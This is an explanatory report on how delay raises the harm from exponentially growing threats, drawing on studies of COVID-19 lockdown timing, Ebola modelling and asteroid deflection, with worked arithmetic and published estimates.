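# The cost of delay in responding to exponentially growing threats

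## Threats that keep doubling and threats that arrive on a date

An uncontrolled outbreak of infectious disease and an asteroid on course for the Earth are both rare, and either could kill a great many people, but delay seems to do a different kind of harm in each case. The outbreak grows every day, so a government that waits a week to respond faces a bigger one. The asteroid stays the same size and will arrive on the same date unless somebody pushes it off its path, so waiting a week leaves the government with the same problem and a week less to deal with it.

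Officials need to know how much this difference matters, because early responses are expensive and usually have to be ordered on poor information. For most of history there was little evidence on this question. COVID-19 provided some, because in March 2020 many governments made similar decisions within days of one another while infections were doubling several times a fortnight.

### Growth, and ways of measuring it

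A *hazard* is the thing that threatens harm, such as a new virus or an asteroid. (Statisticians use "hazard rate" for something else, the chance per unit of time that some event happens.)

*Exponential growth* is growth by the same factor in every equal period. For example, if infections double every three days, 1,000 become 2,000 after three days, 4,000 after six and 8,000 after nine. The increases get larger even though the factor stays the same, with 1,000 new infections in the first three days and 4,000 in the last three.

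The *growth rate*, r, determines the speed of exponential growth. An outbreak that starts with N₀ infections has N₀ × exp(rt) after t days. If r is 0.24 a day, the number of infections is multiplied by exp(0.24), or about 1.27, each day, a rise of 27 per cent. The *doubling time*, which is how long the number takes to double, is equivalent but easier to picture. It equals ln 2 divided by r, so a growth rate of 0.24 a day means a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.24, or 2.9 days.

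*Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimates a growth rate of about 0.24 a day for the United Kingdom's confirmed cases in mid-March 2020. Across the European countries it examines, cases doubled every 2.2 to 4.3 days before governments intervened, with an average of just under three. Confirmed cases undercount infections because many infected people never get tested, but this affects the estimated doubling time less. If a country consistently detects one infection in ten, its confirmed cases double as fast as its infections. Italian hospital and intensive-care admissions, which depend less on who gets tested, doubled every two to three days.

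In 2020 newspapers most often quoted a different figure, the *reproduction number*, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. If it is 3, ten infected people pass the virus to thirty others, who pass it to ninety. An epidemic grows when the number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below, so the number also shows how much transmission must fall to stop the growth, which is by half if it is 2 and by three quarters if it is 4. It does not measure speed, however. If two diseases both have a reproduction number of 2.2, the one whose carriers pass it on within a few days will spread much faster than the one whose carriers take a week or more. Pellis and colleagues give an example in which a reproduction number of 2.2 corresponds to a doubling time of 7.4 days under one set of assumptions and about 3.5 days under another. They prefer to use the growth rate, together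 with the delay before a new infection appears in the data, to decide how soon to act.

A *counterfactual* is an estimate of what would have happened if one thing had been different. In this report, that is nearly always the date on which a government acted. For example, *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025) reports the UK pandemic inquiry's conclusion that locking down one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. *Lead time* is the time between an action and when the harm would occur. A spacecraft that strikes an asteroid ten years before the asteroid is due to hit Earth has a lead time of ten years. A *fixed-date threat* is one whose size and arrival time do not depend on when the response begins. An asteroid is the clearest example because astronomers can calculate its path years in advance.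 They already know that the asteroid Apophis will pass very close to Earth in 2029 and miss, as the Planetary Society's *When to worry about an asteroid impact* notes.

### England and the United States in March 2020

The evidence on delay comes largely from a few weeks in two countries, and the dates are easy to confuse.

The first national measure in the United Kingdom was mild. From 13 March the government asked people with symptoms to isolate at home. On Monday 16 March, in *PM statement on coronavirus*, Prime Minister Boris Johnson (2020) asked everyone to stop non-essential contact and travel, to work from home where they could, and to keep away from pubs, clubs and theatres. If anyone in a household had symptoms, the whole household was to stay in for fourteen days. All of this was advice. Pubs and restaurants closed on 20 March. On the evening of Monday 23 March, in *Prime Minister's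 statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, Johnson (2020) announced a lockdown, telling people "you must stay at home". They could leave only for basic shopping, one form of exercise a day, medical needs, and work they could not do from home. Shops selling non-essential goods had to shut, public gatherings of more than two people had to stop, and the police were to have powers to fine those who refused. The regulations that gave these rules legal force in England took effect on 26 March. A *lockdown* is a legal order to stay at home and close most businesses, as distinct from advice or people's own caution. England's is usually dated to the announcement on 23 March.

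Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March, exactly one week after he gave the advice, so a lockdown "one week earlier" would have come on the day of the advice, before people had changed their habits much. By 23 March many had, and Johnson said in his address that day that huge numbers were already complying. Any estimate of the harm done by the delay has to separate the effect of the lockdown from the effect of a week in which many people had begun to stay at home without one.

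The government also thought that week that it had more time than it did. Johnson said on 16 March that without drastic action cases could double "every 5 or 6 days", which was the consensus of SAGE, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. SAGE had based this estimate mostly on early data from China. Pellis and colleagues took their own estimate of three days to the government's epidemic modelling committee on 20 March, where a separate analysis by Public Health England also suggested faster doubling, and by their account SAGE revised its estimate quickly. Over seven days, cases that double every five or six days grow to between 2.2 and 2.6 times their starting number, while cases that double every three days grow to five times that number.

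A second delay made the first one harder to notice. On average, symptoms appeared about five days after infection, and in the UK it took about five more days for patients to reach hospital, where most testing was by then taking place. The number of cases confirmed on any day therefore reflected infections from more than a week earlier. After the measure of 13 March, British cases kept growing at the same exponential rate for nine days, rising about eightfold, before growth began to slow. Pellis and colleagues found a similar pattern in Italy after it closed its schools. A government that introduces a measure and waits to see whether it works before deciding on the next one will see cases double about three times during the wait. On 23 March the same researchers told the modelling committee that hospitals would probably exceed their planned limits even if the government intervened immediately.

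The United States had no single day of this kind. The federal government declared a national emergency on 13 March, which *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic*, a modelling study of 25 countries, treats as the start of firm American policy. Two days later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, urged organisers to cancel or postpone events of 50 people or more for eight weeks. On 16 March the White House lowered the number to ten and asked Americans to follow a fifteen-day plan, as AARP, the American association for older people, reported at the time. The plan, *The President's Coronavirus Guidelines for America* (2020), is a list of recommendations, the first of which is to follow the directions of state and local authorities. Legal orders were left to the states, which moved at different speeds. Ohio's governor, for example, ordered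 all bars and restaurants to close. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, therefore follow the change in transmission county by county from 15 March onwards. In their work, "one week earlier" means starting the whole sequence of changes in behaviour and policy on 8 March, rather than moving a single lockdown from one Monday to the one before, as in England.

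### The simple claim

In its simplest form, the claim is that days of delay matter greatly for a growing threat but hardly at all for one that arrives on a fixed date. If infections double every three days, waiting a week leaves about five times as many to deal with. If an asteroid is due to hit in ten years, waiting a week shortens the lead time by about 0.2 per cent, and the asteroid does not grow in the meantime.

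A response of a fixed size gains less and less time against a threat that keeps doubling. Pellis and colleagues write that a country that managed the extraordinary feat of doubling its hospital capacity would gain three days. By contrast, a rocket that could deflect an asteroid this month can usually deflect it next month too.

I would not lean on "usually" too heavily, though.

The word implies that the push needed to deflect an asteroid stays about the same as its impact date approaches, which asteroid researchers do not assume.

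### Asteroid specialists on the pandemic

During 2020 and 2021 several of them compared the two hazards in print, and they mostly stressed the similarities. The fullest comparison is *Pandemics and NEO Strikes* (a NEO is a near-Earth object), an essay by Clark Chapman, a retired planetary scientist who had worked on impact risk for decades. He seems to have written it in late April 2020. Chapman grants that the two hazards differ in many ways, but he finds them alike in that their timing is counterintuitive, and he concludes that it is "often vital to act immediately and never procrastinate".

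On the pandemic, he complains that politicians and reporters did not understand how exponential growth affects figures taken at different stages of an illness. He writes that a month to six weeks typically passes between infection and death, so dividing today's deaths by today's cases gives a meaningless death rate. State governors who seemed to be exaggerating when they ordered large stocks of equipment may have been ordering too little. He cites a common view among pandemic experts that the United States lost four to six weeks in preparing tests and other measures.

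Chapman's asteroid example is 2011 AG5, which for a time had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 5 February 2040. He reckons that a critical step had to come more than 27 years before then, which makes it a strong counterexample to the idea that a distant date leaves plenty of time. In his account, the asteroid is urgent because building a spacecraft, flying it to the target, and waiting for a slight change of course to add up to a miss each take years, not because the threat grows. He counts the time lost to the virus in weeks and the time needed for the asteroid in decades, and an argument for starting decades ahead does not show that a particular week matters in responding to the virus.

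Scientific American's *Why an Asteroid Strike Is like a Pandemic*, a 2021 opinion article, takes the comparison further. It opens by describing both COVID-19 and an asteroid strike as threats that grow relentlessly until what was preventable becomes inevitable. That description is literally true only of the virus. The article later makes a better argument, that the mathematics of orbits may be "as heartless as the exponential growth" of an outbreak because changing an asteroid's path is far easier years or decades in advance and gets harder as the impact approaches. If so, the effort needed to deflect an asteroid grows while people wait. The comparison with an epidemic depends on how fast that effort grows, and the article does not give a rate.

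Other comparisons focused more on preparation than on response. *What can the COVID-19 pandemic teach the planetary defense community?* (Karl, 2021), a paper for a conference on defending Earth against asteroids, describes both pandemics and asteroid impacts as a matter of "when, not if." Karl observes that money tends to arrive only after a disaster, when dealing with it costs far more than preparing would have. He also expects the public to tire of repeated warnings, as it did during the pandemic, though he thinks this may matter less for an asteroid, where success depends less on how ordinary people behave. He does not discuss the effect of delaying by a day or a week. Bill Nye, in a 2021 column for the Planetary Society, and the B612 Foundation, which works on finding asteroids, in *Preparing for the Next Disruption*, also used the pandemic to argue for planning ahead.

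The specialists whom David (2020) interviewed for *How the coronavirus pandemic can help us prepare for an asteroid impact* held similar views. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, put early detection first among the parallels because it leaves more chances to act. Thomas Jones, a former astronaut, came closest to addressing delay during a crisis when he warned that if countries responded separately and at different speeds, they would lose time and with it some of their options for deflecting an asteroid.

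None of these authors set out to measure the cost of delay, and several were arguing for funding for telescopes and test missions, a case that the comparison with COVID-19 helped. They also use "waiting" for two different failures: neglecting to build telescopes or stockpile equipment before any particular threat has appeared, and hesitating once one has. The simple claim is about hesitation, and only Chapman, Jones and the Scientific American article offer much on that. Still, they all raise a serious objection, which is that a threat can keep its size and its date while the means of stopping it become more expensive or disappear.

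The claim therefore needs testing for both kinds of threat. For outbreaks, it is unclear whether acting a few days sooner would have saved as many lives as the doubling time suggests, given that people were already changing their behaviour and governments did not know how fast the virus was spreading. For asteroids, it is unclear how steeply the required effort rises as the lead time shrinks, and whether there are dates after which another week's delay would make an impact impossible to prevent.

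## What a day of delay costs when a threat keeps doubling

If the final harm from an outbreak is proportional to the number of people catching the disease when the response takes hold, the growth rate determines how much waiting increases that harm in percentage terms. A very simple model of an outbreak satisfies this condition.

### The arithmetic

Suppose daily new infections grow at a rate r until a response takes hold, then shrink at a steady rate d. If N people are infected per day at the turning point, there are about N/r infections before it and N/d after it, for a total of about N × (1/r + 1/d). Since r and d don't depend on when the response takes hold, total infections are proportional to N. Deaths are too, if a constant fraction of infected people die.

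In England in spring 2020, r was about 0.19 a day and d about 0.034, which makes N/d more than five times N/r. Most of the harm in such an outbreak therefore comes after the response has started to work, while infections fall slowly from their peak.

If the response is delayed by k days, infections keep growing, so N becomes N × exp(rk) and the total harm is exp(rk) times as large. Acting k days earlier divides the harm by the same factor. The *share averted*, the fraction of the total harm that the earlier response would have prevented, is 1 − exp(−rk).

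In *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first wave, Steinegger, Granell and colleagues (2023) point out that delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths. If infections double every three days, acting a week earlier averts 80 per cent of the harm. If they double every seven days, it averts half, and if they double every twenty days, it averts 22 per cent.

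The formula depends on three assumptions, any of which can fail. The first is that the growth rate stays constant over the period of delay. If people have already begun to stay at home, the outbreak grows more slowly and responding earlier averts less. The second is that the response works equally well whenever it starts, but people might be less willing to obey an order when few of their neighbours have fallen ill. The third is that the outbreak is far from saturation, the point at which the virus begins to run out of people to infect. The formula also leaves out the downsides of the response itself, so it is not enough to show that acting earlier is better.

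### England's first wave as plain exponential growth

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) applied nearly the same reasoning to England in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. Most epidemic models need assumptions about how long people stay infectious and how many others they infect. Arnold and colleagues modelled the growth of confirmed cases directly to avoid these assumptions.

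The data were positive tests from public health laboratories and hospitals, which covered health and care workers and patients with a clinical need. These tests missed most infections, but the criteria for testing stayed fairly stable. The series runs from 3 March 2020, the first full day with more than 100 cumulative cases, to 1 June, when primary schools reopened.

If cumulative cases grow by the same factor every day, each day's new cases are a constant fraction of the running total. A graph of new cases against the running total is then a straight line, and a slope of 0.21 means growth of 21 per cent a day. When transmission falls, the slope changes. Arnold and colleagues fitted a spline of three straight segments joined at two points called knots. They attributed one knot to the social distancing advice, whose first full day was 17 March, and the other to the lockdown, whose first full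 day was 24 March. Because infections take time to appear in test results, they allowed each effect to appear up to 21 days late, tried every possible pair of dates, and kept the five pairs that best reproduced the observed cases.

By these estimates, cases grew by about 21 per cent a day until 20 to 23 March, then by about 6 per cent a day until 3 to 7 April. After that they fell by 3 to 4 per cent a day.

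The researchers then simulated three histories 100,000 times each: one with the measures on their actual dates, one with both measures a week earlier and one with both two weeks earlier. Each run multiplied the previous day's new cases by a growth factor drawn at random around the estimate for that period, so the final totals reflected the uncertainty about growth. For the two histories with earlier measures, they changed only the knots, moving them 7 or 14 days earlier.

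With the measures introduced on their actual dates, the simulations produced an average of 158,339 confirmed cases by 1 June, close to the 154,027 that England recorded. Moving the measures a week earlier cut this by 74 per cent, to 40,947, and moving them two weeks earlier cut it by 93 per cent, to 10,494.

The formula gives the same answers. A daily factor of 1.21 corresponds to a growth rate of 0.19 per day and a doubling time of 3.6 days. It compounds to a factor of 3.8 over one week and 14.4 over two, so the shares averted are 1 − 1/3.8, or 74 per cent, and 1 − 1/14.4, or 93 per cent. The middle period of slower growth doesn't change these shares, because it shifts in time with everything else.

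This agreement checks the arithmetic but is hardly evidence about the epidemic, since the simulations share the formula's assumptions. It does show that the result depends little on detail. The five best-fitting pairs of dates imply initial growth factors between 1.204 and 1.228, which would put the share averted by acting one week earlier between 73 and 76 per cent.

The result depends much more on what "one week earlier" means. Arnold and colleagues moved both the advice and the lockdown, so that the advice would have begun on 10 March and the lockdown on 17 March. Bringing forward only the lockdown would have removed seven days on which cases were growing by about 6 per cent a day rather than 21 per cent. A rough calculation with their growth factors then gives a reduction of about 40 per cent.

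The first knot falls three to six days after the distancing advice took effect, but the delays that Pellis and colleagues reported imply that a typical infection took about ten days to lead to a hospital test. Some of the slowdown therefore probably began before the government asked people to distance. Arnold and colleagues assume that the policies caused the changes in growth. If they were wrong, the figure of 74 per cent would still hold, because it describes what would have happened had every change in behaviour come a week sooner, whatever caused it. But it would then be harder to claim that the government could have brought all of those changes forward.

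They estimated deaths by multiplying cases by a fixed ratio. By this method, acting one week earlier would have prevented 34,385 deaths in all settings, or 20,740 counting only hospital deaths. They consider the hospital figure more reliable because care homes had almost a separate epidemic, driven by poor protective equipment and the transfer of patients from hospitals. Distancing and lockdown would have done less to slow that epidemic. Other models of the same weeks mostly give lower totals.

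### Rising costs and falling gains

People who discuss delay often mix up three quantities, and only one of them stays constant.

The *relative cost of a day's delay* is the percentage by which one more day of waiting raises the final harm. It equals exp(r) − 1, which for England was 21 per cent. It is the same at a hundred cases as at a hundred thousand.

Each further day of delay adds 21 per cent to the death total, so it adds more deaths than the day before. Starting earlier prevents fewer deaths with each extra day, because fewer are left to prevent. The table gives total deaths in England by 1 June for four start dates. The first three rows come from simulations by Arnold and colleagues, and the last applies the formula to their total.

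| Start of the measures | Deaths by 1 June | Deaths added by the latest week of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks earlier | 3,075 | – |
| One week earlier | 11,998 | about 8,900 |
| Actual dates | 46,393 | about 34,400 |
| One week later | about 176,000 | about 130,000 |

Each row is nearly four times the one above it. Responding a week earlier would have saved about 34,000 lives, and a second week would have saved about 9,000 more. The gains also shrink within the first week, from roughly 8,000 lives for the first day to 2,600 for the seventh.

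A government that is already late therefore has more reason to hurry than it did a week earlier. But the benefit of each additional day of earliness shrinks the sooner a government acts, while each extra day of restrictions does about as much harm as the last, so at some point acting earlier stops being worth it.

The assumption about saturation is also less plausible in the bottom row of the table. Steinegger and colleagues used a fatality rate of 1.18 per cent of infections for Spain. If England's was similar, 176,000 deaths would mean about 15 million infections, more than a quarter of the population. Growth would have slowed before then as more people became immune and frightened people stayed at home, so a further week of delay would probably have caused fewer deaths than the table shows.

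### A late start also means a longer lockdown

Governments often delay restrictions in order to spare people and businesses from them, but the same arithmetic suggests that waiting can lengthen the restrictions.

Suppose a government will lift a lockdown only when new cases have fallen to some fixed level. If cases grow at rate r before the lockdown, delaying it by k days makes the peak exp(rk) times as high. If cases then fall at rate d, the lockdown has to last x days longer, where exp(dx) = exp(rk), so x = (r/d) × k.

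In England cases rose much faster than they later fell. They grew at a rate of 0.19 a day and declined at 0.034 a day, a ratio of about 5.7, so a week's delay should add about 40 days to the lockdown needed to reach a given level of cases. Arnold and colleagues estimated that the lockdown took 69 days to bring new confirmed cases down to 636 a day and would have taken 35 had it begun a week earlier, a difference of 34 days. This calculation is very sensitive to the rate of decline, which they estimated at between 3.1 and 3.5 per cent a day. At 4 per cent, the ratio would give 33 extra days.

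For a two-week delay, the formula gives 80 extra days, longer than the entire lockdown. This is consistent with their finding that daily cases would never have exceeded 636 if England had acted two weeks earlier.

By one estimate, each day of waiting added almost five days of lockdown. The actual lockdown began on 24 March and ran to 1 June, but one that began on 17 March could have ended on 21 April. This holds only if the government waits for cases to fall to the same level before reopening. If it had fixed the end date in advance, starting sooner would have saved lives but would not have shortened the restrictions.

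### Why the cost is hard to see at the time

Deaths are the most reliable sign of how serious an outbreak is, but they lag behind infections. Steinegger and colleagues used an average of 5.2 days from infection to symptoms in their model of Spain. Spanish health authorities reported a median of 11 days from symptoms to death, and a quarter of deaths came after more than 17 days. A typical death therefore comes about 16 days after infection, and reporting adds further delay. Chapman's figure of a month to six weeks is considerably longer.

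At England's initial growth rate, new infections multiply by 21 in 16 days and by 55 in three weeks. At the faster rate that Pellis and colleagues estimated for the United Kingdom, new infections multiply by about 150 in three weeks.

If 1.18 per cent of infections are fatal, one death a day in an outbreak corresponds to about 85 new infections a day three weeks earlier. By the time that death is recorded, growth of 21 per cent a day has raised new infections to about 4,600 a day. This example slightly overstates the gap because recently infected people outnumber those infected earlier while an outbreak is growing. A disproportionate number of each day's deaths therefore occur soon after infection, which makes the effective lag shorter than the average.

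The lag also hides the benefit of acting. If a government could freeze new infections at today's level, daily deaths would still climb for weeks, to between 20 and 55 times today's number. Voters would see deaths rise under the restrictions, and some would conclude that the restrictions had failed.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

Even people who know the current number of cases and how fast it is doubling tend to greatly underestimate how many there will be later. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias.

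In a classic 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index that grew by a factor of about 2.7 every year and asked them to estimate a later value. The correct value for the tenth year was about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 per cent of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Wagenaar returned to the data in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978), which reports that people extrapolated at a constant growth rate, typically less than a fifth of the true one. Someone who made the same mistake about England's outbreak would have expected cases to roughly double in three weeks, when they were on course to grow 55-fold.

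A low answer in that experiment was not necessarily a mistake, because a participant who expected the growth to level off, as real growth usually does, would also have answered far below 22,000. The bias also weakens for decreasing series. People did considerably better with them in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a follow-up to the 1975 study, and about a quarter of those who were shown numbers extrapolated correctly.

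Experiments during the pandemic dealt with part of this problem by telling participants how fast cases were growing. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the national number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in something close to a straight line, although cases were growing exponentially. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 per cent.

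In the second experiment, some participants first read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely than those of a control group. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, and then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half of them made the forecast in one step, while the other half first guessed the number at four intermediate points, three days apart. The second group's final forecasts were 173 per cent higher.

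In both experiments, the participants who had help also supported social distancing more. The evidence for this is weaker than for the change in forecasts. Both differences in support were statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024), and the participants were answering a survey rather than deciding whether to stay at home.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested how the wording of a growth rate affects people's estimates. On 25 and 26 March 2020, they asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none in science or engineering, how many cases a country with 974 would have after 30 days. If cases grow by 26 per cent a day, the answer is about a million. The median guess was 15,000 among students told this rate and 256,000 among students told instead that cases double every three days, which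 is the same speed.

They also asked how many cases would be avoided in the 30 days by measures that cut daily growth to 9 per cent. The correct answer is about 985,000, but the median guess was 8,600 when growth was expressed as a rate and 82,000 when it was expressed as a doubling time. They asked other students how much time the measures would gain before the country reached a million cases, and these guesses were much closer. The correct answer is about 50 days, and the median guesses were 60 days with growth rates and 50 with doubling times.

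This bias may not explain the late lockdowns of 2020, because the participants were students and members of the public, while governments had epidemiologists. British advisers understood exponential growth. Their serious mistake that month was to believe that cases were doubling every five or six days. The bias may have mattered more for the politicians who had to act on the advice and for the public whose support they needed.

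### A slower epidemic

Six years earlier, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had estimated the cost of delay for Ebola, a disease that spreads much more slowly, during the epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. In September 2014, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* that cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone.

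Their spreadsheet model followed patients from infection through incubation and illness. It sorted the sick into those in hospitals or Ebola treatment units, those at home with some protection against spreading the disease, and those at home with none, who infected the most people. The modellers found that the epidemic would shrink and eventually end if about 70 per cent of patients were in the first two groups.

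To measure the effect of delay, the researchers varied only the date on which the share of patients in treatment units began to rise. In each case, they assumed that it would rise in steps from 10 to 70 per cent over 90 days. Starting on 23 September led to a peak of 1,335 new cases a day, and starting 30 days later raised the peak to 4,178. With a start on 22 November, daily cases had reached 10,184 on 20 January 2015, the last day in the model.

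The formula predicts that a 30-day delay should multiply cases by 2.8 if they double every 20 days and by 4 if they double every 15. The first delay multiplied the peak by 3.1, which implies a doubling time of about 18 days, within Liberia's range. The second multiplied the final figure by only 2.4, perhaps because the model ended before that epidemic had peaked. Meltzer and colleagues summarised both results as cases roughly tripling with every 30 days of delay. They also thought the true number of cases might be 2.5 times the reported number, but a constant undercount doesn't change these ratios.

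At the speed Ebola spread in Liberia, each day of delay adds about 4 per cent to the peak, compared with 21 per cent for COVID-19 in England in March 2020. A month's delay in Liberia therefore raised the peak by a smaller proportion than a week's delay in England.

The estimate had some influence. *Ebola in West Africa*, the CDC's own account of its work, describes the model as key to a faster and larger response, and says it predicted "a severe penalty for delay". The agency concluded that responders should measure progress in hours and days. Counting hours seems excessive for a disease with a relative cost of 4 per cent a day, though it may have helped get governments to act.

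Constant growth was a good assumption in the short run. When Meltzer and colleagues compared their model with cases reported about two weeks after their data ended, it was within 9 per cent for both Liberia and Sierra Leone. Over four months, the assumption was very poor for Liberia. According to CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015), the original model implied about 226,000 cases there by 27 December if nobody intervened further or changed their behaviour, but Liberia had reported only 8,012. For Sierra Leone the model projected too few cases, 7,600 compared with 9,409 reported.

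The figure of 226,000 assumed no further action, so it was not a forecast of what would happen, and both aid and changes in behaviour followed. But the timing of Liberia's peak raises doubts about the estimated effect of delay. Reported cases there peaked in mid-September at about 600 a week, or fewer than 90 a day. Growth had therefore stopped before 23 September, the earliest of the three starting dates the modellers compared.

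## Simulations of earlier COVID-19 lockdowns

Meltzer and colleagues projected the Ebola epidemic while it was still under way. Researchers who modeled an earlier response to COVID-19 did so after the first wave had peaked in most places, so they could fit their models to what had happened. Many of these models also account for factors the simple formula leaves out, such as growing immunity and differences in when the virus reached each region.

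### How a model produces a counterfactual

The usual epidemic model sorts a population into groups and moves people between them day by day. People start out susceptible, meaning they can catch the disease. Once infected, they spend a few days in an "exposed" group, in which they cannot yet infect others, then become infectious, and finally recover or die. The number of new infections each day depends on how many people are infectious, how many are still susceptible, and the transmission rate, which reflects how often people meet and how easily the virus passes between them. A lockdown lowers the transmission rate.

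Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, modelled the epidemic in England and fitted the model separately to each of seven health service regions. They divided people by age, gave care home residents and staff their own groups, and followed hospital patients through general wards and intensive care.

Transmission rates can't be observed directly, so the researchers had to infer them. They started with guesses at the unknown quantities, including when the epidemic took off in each region, how high the transmission rate was in each period, and what fraction of infected people die. A computer ran the model with these guesses and compared the simulated deaths, hospital admissions and occupied beds with the real figures. It repeated this many times, keeping each set of guesses in proportion to how well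 it matched the data, which produced a large collection of plausible epidemics. The 95 per cent *credible interval* for a quantity is the range that contains its value in 95 per cent of those epidemics.

One kind of data is rarely enough, because very different epidemics can fit it. The same number of deaths could come from a few infections with a very lethal virus or many infections with a milder one. Antibody surveys help to tell these apart by showing how many people have been infected. Using tests on blood donors, Knock and colleagues estimated that about 1 per cent of infections were fatal at the start of the first wave, and that the share of people who had caught the virus by December 2020 ranged from 7.6 per cent in the South West to 22.3 per cent in London. Most people in England were therefore still susceptible in the spring.

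To create the counterfactual, the modellers move the date on which the transmission rate falls and keep everything else they have inferred. They then rerun each plausible epidemic and count the deaths.

A model that closely matches the real epidemic can still be wrong about what would have happened under an earlier lockdown, because there are no data on that scenario. The simulation of an earlier lockdown assumes that the measures the modellers shifted to an earlier date were what lowered transmission, and that they would have lowered it by as much a week earlier. Matching the real epidemic cannot test either assumption.

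### England, a week earlier and a week later

Knock and colleagues estimated that 48,600 people died in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020. In their model, locking down a week earlier reduces deaths to 25,600 (95 per cent credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), and locking down a week later increases them to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700).

The earlier lockdown therefore saves 23,000 lives, or 47 per cent of the total of 48,600 deaths. The ends of the interval correspond to 10,200 and 32,700 lives saved, or 21 and 67 per cent of that total.

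Locking down a week later adds 84,200 deaths, nearly four times as many as locking down a week earlier prevents. Exponential growth alone produces this kind of imbalance, as it did in Arnold and colleagues' figures. The central estimates imply that deaths multiply by 1.9 over the earlier week of delay and by 2.7 over the later one, but both factors are very uncertain. Any factor between about 1.9 and 3.1 fits inside both intervals, so the results are compatible with each week of delay multiplying deaths by the same amount.

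The epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than in the rest of the country, so the national lockdown reached those areas at a later stage. London had an estimated 96 deaths per 100,000 people in the first wave, compared with 86 nationally, even though its population is younger and fewer of its people live in care homes. Deaths were more sensitive to the lockdown date in regions where the epidemic was less established. A lockdown one week later would have raised deaths by 117 per cent in London and by 248 per cent in the North East and Yorkshire, although Knock and colleagues stress that the regional figures are very uncertain. Saturation may explain part of the gap, since London had already had more infections.

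Ending the lockdown later would have achieved much less than starting it earlier. Ending it two weeks later would have prevented an estimated 8,300 deaths before 2 December (95 per cent interval 1,100 to 14,100), while starting it one week earlier would have prevented an estimated 23,000 by July. Starting earlier replaces a week of rapid growth, whereas ending later only prolongs a decline when infections are already low.

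### The United States, Italy, Spain and China

Pei and colleagues modelled 3,142 US counties and the movement of people between them. They based this movement on census commuting data until 15 March 2020, then scaled it down using mobile data on visits to shops, restaurants and similar places. They estimated local transmission rates from 15 March to 3 May by adjusting them day by day to keep the simulated epidemic close to reported cases and deaths.

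Two simulations then started the same sequence on 8 March and 1 March. Whatever had lowered transmission in a county, whether a governor's order, office closures or fear, therefore took effect one or two weeks sooner.

The figures changed between versions. In the preprint of May 2020, Pei and colleagues estimated that starting one week earlier would have averted 55 per cent of the deaths reported by 3 May, with an interval of 46 to 62 per cent. At least one summary wrongly applied this figure to measures "1-2 weeks earlier". A revised preprint gave 54 per cent (about 35,300 deaths) for one week and 89 per cent (about 58,300) for two. The journal version, published in December, had a slightly higher two-week estimate of more than 59,000 lives, according to the publisher's announcement, which appeared as Lab Manager's *59,000 US Lives May Have Been Saved If Social Distancing Were Implemented*.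 The preprint concentrated on large cities, while in the journal Pei and colleagues reported marked falls in transmission throughout the country, at different times in different places.

The estimates vary widely around the national average. In the revised preprint, the New York metropolitan area would have avoided 86 per cent of its deaths by acting a week earlier. Under the simple formula, that corresponds to infections doubling every two and a half days, compared with about six days for the national figure.

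Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University objected that the preprint by Pei and colleagues treated all the measures as one bundle, which limits what governments can learn from it. A governor could not use it to decide which order to issue first, for example. The modellers acknowledged that people might have complied less readily a week earlier, when fewer knew how great the risk was.

Palladino, Bollon and colleagues (2020) used a simpler method for Italy in *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation*. They fitted one exponential curve to daily confirmed cases before the lockdown took effect and another to those after it. The lockdown began on 9 March, and they assumed its effect would take two weeks to appear in the data. Until the effect appeared, cases grew at a rate of 0.14 a day, doubling every five days. They moved the break between the curves a week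 earlier, then used a second model to convert confirmed cases into hospital admissions and deaths.

In the simulation of an earlier lockdown, confirmed cases by 3 May fell by 60 per cent, from 210,717 to 84,626. Deaths fell by 44 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 38 to 50), from 28,884 to 16,080, and the peak number of patients in intensive care fell from 4,068 to 2,286. Palladino and colleagues think that they underestimated the lives saved, because they did not allow for the worse care that patients received when hospitals in the hardest-hit areas ran short of ventilators.

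Steinegger and colleagues estimated much faster growth in Spain, where infections doubled every 2.55 days before the response began. At that rate, starting the entire response, including the lockdown, a week earlier would have averted about 85 per cent of infections.

In Spain, the reproduction number began to fall around 10 March, five days before the national lockdown, as regional governments closed schools and people travelled less. One simulation removed this early fall but kept the lockdown on 15 March. It produced an estimate of 45,400 deaths (95 per cent interval 37,400 to 58,000), compared with the 27,800 that Spain reported. All of this difference comes from changes in the few days before the lockdown.

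The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reports an estimate by Yang and colleagues that China would have had 40,991 cases by the end of April 2020 if it had intervened five days earlier, and 351,874 if it had intervened five days later. That is an 8.6-fold increase over ten days, or about 2.9-fold for every five days of delay. The review reports a similar result for Germany, where Dehning and colleagues found that moving social distancing five days in either direction changed the number of cases at least threefold.

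### Why one week is worth 44 per cent in one study and 85 in another

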